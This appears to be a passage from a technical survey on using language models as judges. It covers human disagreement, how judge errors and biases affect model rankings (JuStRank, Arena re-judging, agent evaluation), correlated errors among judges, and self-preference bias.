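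Models resolve ambiguity in different ways. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model for a single answer and, separately, for all answers that could apply. When a model's single answer was that a summary was not fluent, its list of possible answers also included "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

The evidence about people is weaker because the datasets contained only their forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the sets of answers people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on the models' behaviour. The 31% loss is the largest they found under those assumptions, and the loss with real people's answers could be quite different. On some tasks, both methods chose the same judge.

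Their remedy requires fairly little extra data. If a researcher already has forced-choice ratings, about 100 items with both kinds of answer are enough to estimate how people resolve ambiguity. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having both kinds of answer for every item, although the 100 human answers were again simulated.

### The majority or the spread of opinion

People can also disagree because they give different weight to the same qualities. *JudgeProfile* (2026) looked at 21 pairs of answers on which seven raters disagreed. The raters agreed on the overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on comparisons of individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Two readers may both find one answer more accurate and the other more concise, and still prefer different answers. The sample is small, but if this is typical, a judge that reports only the majority's choice leaves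 out a real difference in taste.

That does no harm to a developer who needs only one verdict per pair, but a leaderboard also needs the spread of people's preferences. If people prefer model A's answer to model B's by 60 to 40 on every request, a judge that always follows the majority ranks the two models in the right order but gives A a win rate of 100% instead of 60%.

However, reproducing the spread lowers a judge's agreement rate. When people split 70–30 on a pair, a judge that always picks the popular answer matches 70% of votes, while one that picks it randomly 70% of the time matches only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

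A judge can avoid this conflict by giving a probability. If it outputs 70%, the developer can read off the majority's choice and the leaderboard can use the number itself. The Brier score also rewards this answer. When 70% of people prefer an option, the expected error is 0.21 for a stated probability of 70% and 0.30 for one of 100%. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a reliable judge must model the full distribution of preferences in its target population.

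Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't produce this distribution. Elangovan and colleagues' MNLI experiment used settings that make a model's answers vary, yet on the items people disagreed about most, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha across its own runs was 0.93, compared with 0.04 between people.

Language models also seem to be poor at predicting disagreement when that is the explicit task. Ni and colleagues (2026) found this to be generally true across several tasks, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) aims to improve this ability by training judges to match the distribution of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) has the same aim but adjusts a judge's internal activations instead of retraining the model.

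Measuring success is difficult when each item has only a few human ratings, so Elangovan and colleagues group items by their most common human label and compare the overall distribution of human labels in each group with the judge's. But suppose people split 70–30 in favour of the first answer on each of ten pairs. A judge that picks the first answer on seven pairs and the second on three matches this distribution exactly, even though it disagrees with the majority on three pairs and doesn't reproduce the split on any pair. Guerdan and colleagues point out that the measure also inherits the problems of forced choice.

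Models may still be able to tell which items people disagree on, which is easier than predicting how opinions split. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. A developer could therefore run several models and send the items they disagree on to human raters.

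## JuStRank: ranking judges by the model rankings they produce

Developers often want to know which of several models is best, so they care less about a judge's individual verdicts than about the totals. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well judges rank models. They had 48 judges score the same answers, turned each judge's scores into a ranking of models, and ordered the judges by how closely these rankings matched one derived from human votes.

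### The judges and the human ranking

The answers came from 63 models, each of which replied to Arena-Hard's 500 requests. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were made by using ten language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, with four prompts each.

| Prompt | What the judge outputs | Average Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A score from 0 to 100 | 0.75 |
| Label | One of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" | 0.74 |
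| Comparison | A five-step verdict on whether the answer is better than GPT-4-0314's | 0.71 |
| Yes or no | The probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is good | 0.68 |

Gera and colleagues tried several ways of turning each judge's scores into a model ranking, such as taking the mean or fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The choice of method made no significant difference.

The human ranking comes from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English requests, and covers 59 of the 63 models. Arena's data didn't include the requests or the answers, so the judges scored answers to Arena-Hard's requests instead. Gera and colleagues assume that the two sets of requests are similar enough, since LMSYS designed Arena-Hard to resemble Arena's difficult requests. If a model does better on one set than on the other, even a perfect judge would seem to rank it wrongly.

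### The best and worst judges

Qwen2.5-72B with the label prompt came first, with a tau of 0.827 and about 150 of the 1,711 pairs of models in the wrong order. Mistral Large with the yes-or-no prompt came last, with a tau of 0.363 and about 545 pairs in the wrong order. Mistral Large reached 0.811 with the label prompt, so changing the prompt moved it from last place to near the top.

A small reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 0.823 and came second. The ten best models in the summary table range from 0.83 to 0.78, a difference of about 40 pairs. Gera and colleagues list each model's score with its best combination of prompt and ranking method. They tried about a dozen combinations for each language model, so luck probably raised some of these figures. The judges and the models they ranked date from 2024 or earlier.

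The comparison prompt's low average is surprising, because language models often match people better when they compare two answers. GPT-4o was the only judge that clearly did best with this prompt. Gao and colleagues also found a split between judges when they held the number of calls to the judge constant: strong judges did slightly better when scoring single answers, while weaker ones did much better when comparing two. Five-step verdicts almost always gave worse rankings than a plain choice between two answers, which may partly explain the low average in JuStRank.

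Gera and colleagues also compared their ranking of judges with RewardBench's, which is based on individual verdicts. Judges that did better on RewardBench didn't always rank models better. However, the two tests used somewhat different prompts, and developers may have fitted newer reward models to RewardBench. RewardBench's labels also mostly record correctness or required refusals, while JuStRank relies on human votes. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that judging answers and ranking models are separate skills. Gao and colleagues describe a cleaner test, which uses the same human votes to check a judge's individual verdicts and to build the human ranking of models.

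### How random errors and bias affect a ranking

There are good theoretical reasons to expect the two levels to differ. Gera and colleagues cite *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) for the point that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are distributed across models as well as on how many errors it makes.

Suppose people prefer model B's answer to model A's in a share w of comparisons. A judge matches each vote with probability a, whichever model wrote the preferred answer. It then picks B when people chose B and it matches them, or when people chose A and it doesn't:

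B's win rate with the judge = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a) = 1/2 + (2a − 1) × (w − 1/2)

As long as a is above 1/2, the model that people prefer stays ahead, but its lead over 50% shrinks to 2a − 1 times its original size.

| Judge's agreement with votes | People prefer B 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 66% | 82% |
| 80% | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| 65% | 53% | 56% | 62% |

A judge with 65% agreement can therefore rank models perfectly, given enough requests. About 100 human votes can distinguish a 60% win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence. The judge needs about 1,070 requests to do the same, because the lead in its verdicts is 3 points instead of 10.

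Bias is harder to overcome, because more requests don't remove it. In the invented example below, people vote on 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer A's in 400 and B's in 600.

| Judge | Matches, where people chose A | Matches, where people chose B | Agreement | Judge's wins for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 260 of 400 | 390 of 600 | 65% | 470–530 |
| Q | 400 of 400 | 480 of 600 | 88% | 520–480 |

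Judge Q agrees with people far more often but ranks the models in the wrong order. If its errors were spread evenly, 88% agreement would give B a win rate of 57.6%. Because all the errors favour A, B's win rate is 9.6 points lower, at 48%, which puts it behind A.

When a judge gives only two possible scores, such as right and wrong, it keeps the models in the correct order as long as it treats them all alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that this guarantee fails with three or more possible scores. Suppose model A deserves a 2 out of 3 for every answer, while model B deserves a 1 for 60% of its answers and a 3 for the rest, an average of 1.8. A judge that mistakes every 2 for a 1, whichever model wrote the answer, lowers A's average to 1 but leaves B's at 1.8, so it ranks B above A.

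A judge's win rates can also be more extreme than people's. If 60% of people prefer B's response on every request, a judge that always picks the majority's choice gives B a 100% win rate while agreeing with only 60% of votes. A judge with the same agreement rate but evenly spread errors would give B a 52% win rate. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether a judge's win rates are too close to even or too extreme.

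### Decisiveness

Most judges in JuStRank gave win rates that were more extreme than people's. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, tended to give a model more than 90% of the wins when people gave it about 80%. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it with a single number, α. They plot the judge's win rate for each pair of models against people's and fit an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. When α is 1, the curve is a straight line and the judge's win rates match people's on average. When α is above 1, the judge's win rates tend to be closer to 0% or 100% than people's, and when it is below 1, they tend to be closer to 50%.

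The last two columns below show what the fitted curves imply for two human win rates.

| Judge | Tau | α | People: 60% | People: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | 0.819 | 1.84 | 64% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, label | 0.817 | 4.76 | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.741 | 0.60 | 57% | 73% |
| Mistral Large, yes or no | 0.369 | 1.17 | 61% | 82% |

(The values of tau differ slightly from those above because they all use Bradley–Terry scores.)

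The first two judges rank models about equally well, but they would give a developer very different impressions of how much better one model is than another. Mistral Large has the most realistic curve of the four but by far the worst ranking. The curve describes only the average, and individual pairs can be far from it. Across all the judges, the squared error of the win rates had almost no correlation with tau (−0.19).

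Gera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Arena's votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls the human win rates towards 50%, as in the 60–40 example. The judges may also rely on simple cues that identify strong models, such as their style. Ties could also contribute, because the win rates exclude them. Judges using the five labels gave many answers the same label, so their win rates cover only the pairs in which they saw a clear difference.

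Decisiveness can be useful for ranking. About 18 requests are enough to tell a 73% win rate from an even one, while a 60% win rate takes about 100. More decisive judges also tended to rank models better, with a correlation of 0.55 between α and tau.

### Bias towards particular models

To measure bias, Gera and colleagues compare the win rates a judge gives a model with those the judge's curve predicts from human votes, and average the differences over all opponents. Without the curve, every decisive judge would appear biased towards strong models and against weak ones. The standard deviation of these averages across models, δ, measures how much a judge tends to favour some models and penalise others. It ranges from 0.061 to 0.140 across judges, or about 6 to 14 points of win rate. Judges with a larger δ tended to rank models worse, with a correlation of −0.56.

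Some of this bias may be noise in the human data. Gera and colleagues included any pair of models with at least ten decisive votes, and the standard error of a win rate based on ten votes is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over opponents reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Qwen2.5-72B's bias with the label prompt is 0.079, or about 8 points. That matters little when one model wins 80% of human votes, but the leader of Arena's current list should win only about 54% against the tenth-placed model. Qwen's curve would raise that to about 60%, so a bias of 8 points could remove most of the lead. A less decisive judge with the same bias would be more likely to rank the two models in the wrong order, which may be why more decisive judges tend to produce better rankings.

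Many judges share the same biases. Most favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Adding more judges doesn't correct an error that most of them make, and their agreement could make the wrong ranking look more reliable. Some judges also favoured the model they were built on, but not consistently.

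### Which verdict-level measures predict a good ranking

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, August 2026) tested which measures of single verdicts predict how well a judge ranks. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on an Android phone, such as creating a folder or finding the nearest car park. Nine graduate students labelled 931 recorded attempts as successes or failures. Two to four of them labelled each attempt, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The 30 judges combine six judging methods with five language models.

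Four agents attempted tasks from six benchmarks. Wang and colleagues treated each agent on each benchmark as a separate entry, which gave 24 success rates to rank. For each judge, they calculated Spearman's rho between its ranking and the human ranking, and checked which verdict-level measures predicted this rho across the 30 judges.

| Verdict-level measure | Correlation with ranking quality | 95% interval |
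|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.00 | −0.23 to 0.30 |

Recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. F1 combines the two, while balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The top three measures are too close to separate, but precision clearly did worse.

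The earlier formula helps to explain why. If an agent really succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share r of successes and a share f of failures, then

success rate according to the judge = f + (r − f) × s

If r and f are the same for every agent, the agents stay in the same order and the gaps between their scores shrink to r − f times their true size, where r − f equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Precision ignores the successes that a judge misses, so a strict judge can have high precision even if it misses many more of one agent's successes than another's.

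| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rho with human ranking | Average error in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| A3 (essential states), GPT-5-mini | 92.3% | 63.8% | 0.90 | 15.9 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

The Qwen judge accepts about 40% of failed attempts, which gives it the lowest precision of all 30 judges and the largest error in its success rates, but it still ranks the agents well. The Claude judge is much stricter, but the factor r − f is nearly the same for both, 0.58 for Qwen and 0.60 for Claude. Claude's worse ranking must therefore come from errors that affect some agents more than others, or from chance, since some entries have only about 20 attempts. The same formula explains how strict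 string matching, in the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, scored every model too low but ranked them almost exactly as people did.

The 0.90 for F1 may not carry over to other judges and tasks. Wang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy and their rankings on the same 931 attempts, so an unusual batch of attempts could affect both. Real success rates ranged from 14% to 89%, which makes the entries easier to rank than closely matched chatbots. Many of the least accurate judges were also too strict, which favours recall over precision as a predictor. With mostly lenient judges, precision might have predicted the rankings better. Whether an agent created a folder is a question of fact, so these results provide little evidence about preferences.

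A related test by Wang and colleagues gave more encouraging results for choosing a judge. They picked the most accurate judge on five of the benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth of 30 on the new benchmark, and its accuracy was on average 2.2 points below the best judge's. A published ranking can therefore keep a developer from choosing a poor judge when the new task closely resembles the old ones.

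### When both answers are right or both are wrong

A judge's ranking of models can also reflect their accuracy, even if the judge never sees the correct answers. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (2026), using five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions and showed a judge pairs of answers from different models. The judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick the answer it considered more likely to be correct. They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' real accuracy.

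The judge put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks, and about 20% on the fifth, SimpleQA. Remeli and Hardt had removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, but this made little difference in the one case they checked, the mathematics benchmark, where tau fell from 0.85 with 27 models to 0.82 with 41.

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. The judge's verdicts on these pairs still helped rank the models. When Remeli and Hardt used these verdicts alone, the average tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. More accurate models also tend to write answers that the judge prefers for reasons other than correctness.

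One reason is that weaker models often fail to stop after their final answer. They repeat the last sentence, or invent another question and answer it too. Remeli and Hardt call this "echo". They found it in 65% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

To find out whether echo itself affects the verdict, they took 500 pairs of answers without it and added three repetitions of the question and answer to one side. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the first answer had the repetitions and rose to 81% when the second did. In 108 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the repetitions had no clear effect, although a moderate effect could go undetected in a sample of that size.

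Echo is a useful cue only while it is more common among weaker models. A developer could remove it by making a model stop on time, and the model would then win more comparisons without its answers becoming more accurate. Echo also can't separate strong chatbots that never have the problem. Correcting for length, formatting and self-preference changed the rankings only slightly, but Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained specifically to score well with a judge. They also didn't collect human votes, so their results show that a judge's ranking can track accuracy, which isn't always what people prefer.

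SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, also provides an extreme case of poor verdicts producing a fairly good ranking. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered only 9.6% of the questions correctly. When Remeli and Hardt asked it to mark single answers as right or wrong, it accepted 91.3% of all attempted answers, although even the best models were right only about half the time. Its ranking of the models still had a tau of 0.67 with their real accuracy, because the few answers it rejected came mostly from the weakest models. It rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models, but only 1.2% to 2.2% from the three most accurate. Another weak judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, had a tau of −0.48 on the same task. It marked most refusals to answer as errors, which penalised models that admitted they didn't know.

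## Four thousand Arena votes re-judged: does the ranking survive a change of judge?

In JuStRank, people and AI judges saw different requests. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, instead gave AI judges the same Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had voted on. They wanted to know whether a developer without human labels can check a judge's conclusion by repeating the test with a judge from another company.

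### The plan and the changes to it

Han and Kim preregistered the study, which means they fixed the prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before collecting the verdicts. This prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave the most attractive result.

The votes date from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept only single-request conversations in which the voter picked a winner. Leaving out ties and "both bad" votes removed 27% of the votes that had passed the earlier filters. They then chose nine models with enough head-to-head votes. Of these, voters ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. The main test has 4,000 comparisons, about 120 for each of 33 pairs of models. Slightly more than half are in English.

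Five judges from three companies judged every comparison in both orders. If a judge didn't pick the same winner both times, the result counted as a tie. All the judging cost about $157.

Han and Kim disclose two changes to the plan. They changed how a majority vote among the judges treats ties, which affects none of the hypotheses. They also dropped a sixth judge, an open model, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, because they would have needed another hosting account. Dropping it can't have decided the main result, which depends on whether the judges' median tau exceeds 0.8. Even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median only to 0.78.

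### Verdicts and rankings

The first hypothesis was that judges would often disagree with individual votes (a median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models well (a median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67, lower than predicted.

| Judge | Kappa | Agreement when the judge picks a winner | Tau | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
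| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

A random ranking would put 18 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order on average, so Luna's was only slightly better than chance.

The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim removed the voters' ties but kept the judges'. The judges tied on 12% to 22% of comparisons, and each of those ties counts as a miss. If voters choose the first and second answers equally often, a judge that ties on a share t of comparisons and matches a share a of the other votes has

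κ = (1 − t) × (2a − 1) / (1 + t)

A judge that ties on 15% of comparisons and matches every other vote would therefore have a kappa of only 0.74. The agreement rates in the table come from solving this formula for a. Leaving out the judges' ties would raise the median kappa from 0.22 to about 0.28, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

The human ranking is itself uncertain, because voters had a statistically significant preference in only 23 of the 33 pairs, and new votes could reverse some of the other ten. Nine models are also too few to tell random errors from bias, a distinction that matters a lot for rankings in JuStRank. Han and Kim found that every judge's tau was within the range that random disagreements would produce.

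The judges do show bias in how they score particular companies' models. Voters ranked Anthropic's three models seventh, eighth and ninth. With a win counting as 1 and a tie as 0.5, Flash-Lite and Haiku gave these models 0.11 and 0.10 less per comparison than voters did. Sonnet gave them 0.07 more, Opus 0.10 more and Luna 0.25 more. The judges that scored Anthropic's models higher had the lower taus.

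This probably isn't a coincidence, because half of the 36 pairs match an Anthropic model against another company's. A judge that is too harsh on the models at the bottom only widens gaps that already point the right way, but a judge that is too generous to them can reverse the order. Some of Flash-Lite's and Haiku's high tau may therefore come from a bias that did no harm on this list. The same bias could have lowered their tau if voters had liked Anthropic's models best.

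### Model strength as a guide

Haiku is smaller, cheaper and older than Opus and Sonnet, but it matched the voters better. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. A low price isn't a reliable guide either, since Flash-Lite and Luna are both cheap but were at opposite ends of the table. Luna ran without reasoning, which may have hurt its result, but Haiku also ran without it.

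Choosing a judge by consistency would also have led to the wrong choice. Opus gave consistent verdicts in both orders on 89% of comparisons, more than any other judge, while Haiku did so on 83%.

Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine methods of reducing bias in five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, reached the highest agreement, 71.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about 15 times the cost. The test sets contain only a few hundred items each, so the 1.5-point difference is too small to show that Flash is the better judge. One of the methods raised Sonnet's agreement by 11.5 points, so the method mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

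A model's strength is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts votes, even if it matters more for judging correctness, as on JudgeBench.

### What a second judge adds

A developer without human votes might run a second judge and accept only the conclusions that both support. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of models for which voters had a statistically significant preference. A judge reaches a conclusion about a pair if its own preference is also statistically significant. Precision is the share of conclusions that match the voters' preference, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs that get a conclusion.

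| Source of the conclusion | Right / reached | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 / 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 / 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Luna | 7 / 14 | 50% | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 / 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 / 8 | 88% | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 / 8 | 88% | 35% |

Average precision rises from 80% for single judges to 90% for pairs of judges, as Han and Kim predicted. The whole gain comes from Luna, because requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite removed no errors, because both were wrong about the same pair of models. A developer who already had a good judge would have lost nearly two thirds of that judge's conclusions by adding Luna, without removing any errors.

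If a developer compares only two models, agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite. With many models, conflicts between the judges are a useful warning. Haiku contradicted six of Luna's 14 conclusions and none of Flash-Lite's 23, which suggests something is wrong with either Haiku or Luna, but only human votes can show which.

More verdicts from the same judge don't solve the problem either. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of models in which voters favoured one by at least 60 to 40, drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons, and checked how often the samples favoured the same model as the voters. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 comparisons were enough to get 22 of the pairs right in at least 95% of samples. With human votes, eight pairs required 50 or more, because individual voters vary more than these judges do. But even 100 comparisons weren't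 enough for Sonnet on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

Judges can agree much more closely when they grade against a fixed standard. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, three judges from three companies graded five models using the same reference answers and rubrics. Their scores differed slightly, but they ranked the models identically. The five models were chosen from across the leaderboard, which makes them easier to rank, and the reference answers leave little room for differences in taste.

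### When all the judges disagree with the voter

In 2,351 comparisons, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner. In 15.8% of these, all three chose the answer that the voter had rejected. If their disagreements with voters had been independent of each other, this would have happened in 3.5%.

If a voter picks an answer that most people would reject, for example by clicking carelessly, all good judges will disagree with that vote. Judges can therefore disagree with the same votes without sharing a bias. The two invented cases below produce almost the same figures as the real data.

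| | Noisy voters, independent judges | Unanimous voters, biased judges |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the more popular answer | 75% | 100% |
| Judges' errors | Each judge picks the less popular answer in 15% of comparisons, independently | All three pick it together in 15%, and each picks it independently in 21% of the rest |
| All three judges oppose the voter | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| Expected if disagreements were independent | 3.4% | 3.5% |
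| New voters who would side with the judges in these comparisons | 74% | 0% |

Repeated votes on the same comparison can separate the two cases, which no analysis of single votes can do. Han and Kim's data contain about 370 comparisons in which all three judges disagreed with the voter. One new vote on each would measure the share of people who side with the judges to within about 5 percentage points, enough to show which case is closer to the truth. Several new votes on each would also help identify the comparisons the judges got wrong. However, the new voters would not have written the requests, so they might miss what the original visitor wanted.

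Han and Kim found two signs that voter noise plays a large part. All three judges reached the same wrong conclusion about only one pair of models, and they all disagreed with voters less often when one model was clearly more popular. Careless voting is common enough to matter. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day voting experiment held online and at a conference, counted votes only from people who had had time to read both answers, and excluded browsers that often failed this check. Only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes passed.

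AI judges still share some errors even when many people label each item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 items from MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also used. Each item had 100 human labels. All nine judges contradicted the human majority on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time.

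Kohli expresses this overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) whose errors have an average correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%.

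With 100 labels per item, careless voters can't explain much of this, except on items where people split almost evenly and even 100 labels may not identify the more popular answer. MNLI also tests logic rather than taste, so the results don't show how much bias judges share when comparing chatbots.

### Arena's twelve judges

Arena (2026) published its own comparison of judges and voters, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, on 30 September. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time.

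The panel was not necessarily wrong in the 39.4% of cases where it disagreed with the vote, because people also disagree with each other. If people would split 61–39 on each comparison, the panel chose the more popular answer every time. If they would split 90–10, it chose the less popular answer in about 37% of comparisons. Ties could also have lowered the agreement rate. If about a quarter of the votes were ties and counted as disagreements, the panel matched roughly 80% of the remaining votes.

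Whatever the explanation, a developer can't treat a unanimous panel as near-certain evidence of what a particular user will prefer.

### Self-preference and the quality of a judge's own answers

Arena's main result is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Most judges also favoured answers from sibling models.

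Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model scoring its own answers higher than others' answers that people consider equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from other texts better than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' self-preference also rose.

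A judge's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked for correctness. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, but they still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong.

Even a judge's preference for its own wrong answers may come from an inability to solve the problem rather than a bias toward its own work. A model that can't solve a problem will probably write a wrong answer and then miss the error when judging it. It might have missed the error in another model's wrong answer just as easily. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only 5 of the 40 points then come from having written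 the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied a correction for this to 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

For tasks without correct answers, researchers need another way to control for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used expert human ratings and still found that some judges favoured their own answers and those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead compared how different judges treat the same model. Four families of open models judged one another's answers in 9,312 trials. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures preference for related models.

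The Qwen and Yi judges both favored their own family's answers, scoring them about 0.08 higher than the other judges did, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.62, compared with 0.54 from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers about 0.50, compared with 0.42. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family and for other families would misstate this bias, because the difference also depends on how good the answers are. The Qwen judge gave other families 0.46, a gap of 0.16 that exaggerates its bias because Qwen's answers were good. The Yi judge gave other families about 0.50, the same as Yi, so its bias doesn't show because Yi's answers were weaker.

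Across the four families, the average gain was 6.7 percentage points. Adding human verdicts to the calculation, on the items where two annotators agreed, didn't reduce it. Familiarity may be a cause, because judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The models are old and fairly small, and the judges reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so the size of the effect may not be the same for current models. But a gain of 7 points would put Arena's tenth-placed model ahead of the leader.

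*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar comparison for answers to medical questions. Eight models ranked all eight answers, including their own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel ranked last, favoured their own. Better answers can't explain this preference, but a judge may agree with the medical opinions in its own answer, so the result doesn't prove that judges recognise their own writing.

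More capable judges may not be any fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could even increase it. In Han and Kim's data, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's models more than voters did, Haiku favoured its own company's models less than voters did, and Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's. Choosing a judge from a company that isn't competing removes one source of bias but doesn't ensure a fair result, as Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models despite being unrelated to them.

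### Data analysis: charts or statistical rigour

Disagreements between judges and voters can also reflect different standards. DSArena is a website where users upload data, describe the analysis they want and vote on reports by two unnamed models. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026, *DSArena*) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months, then had three AI judges vote on 500 of the comparisons.

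| Judge | Agreement with users | Spearman's rho with users' ranking of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The three judges agree with users about equally often on individual comparisons, and none of them ranks the models much like users do. Some of the mismatch is noise, since each model appears in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons. All three judges also had related models among the 12 being ranked, and GPT-5.6 Luna was itself one of the 12.

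But users and judges also favoured different kinds of reports, which random noise can't explain. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls, such as running code or inspecting data, and emphasised validation and statistical support in their explanations. In one comparison of survival data, all three judges preferred the report by GPT-5.6 Terra, and two of them praised its treatment of incomplete observations. The user preferred a report by Claude Opus 4.6 with better charts.

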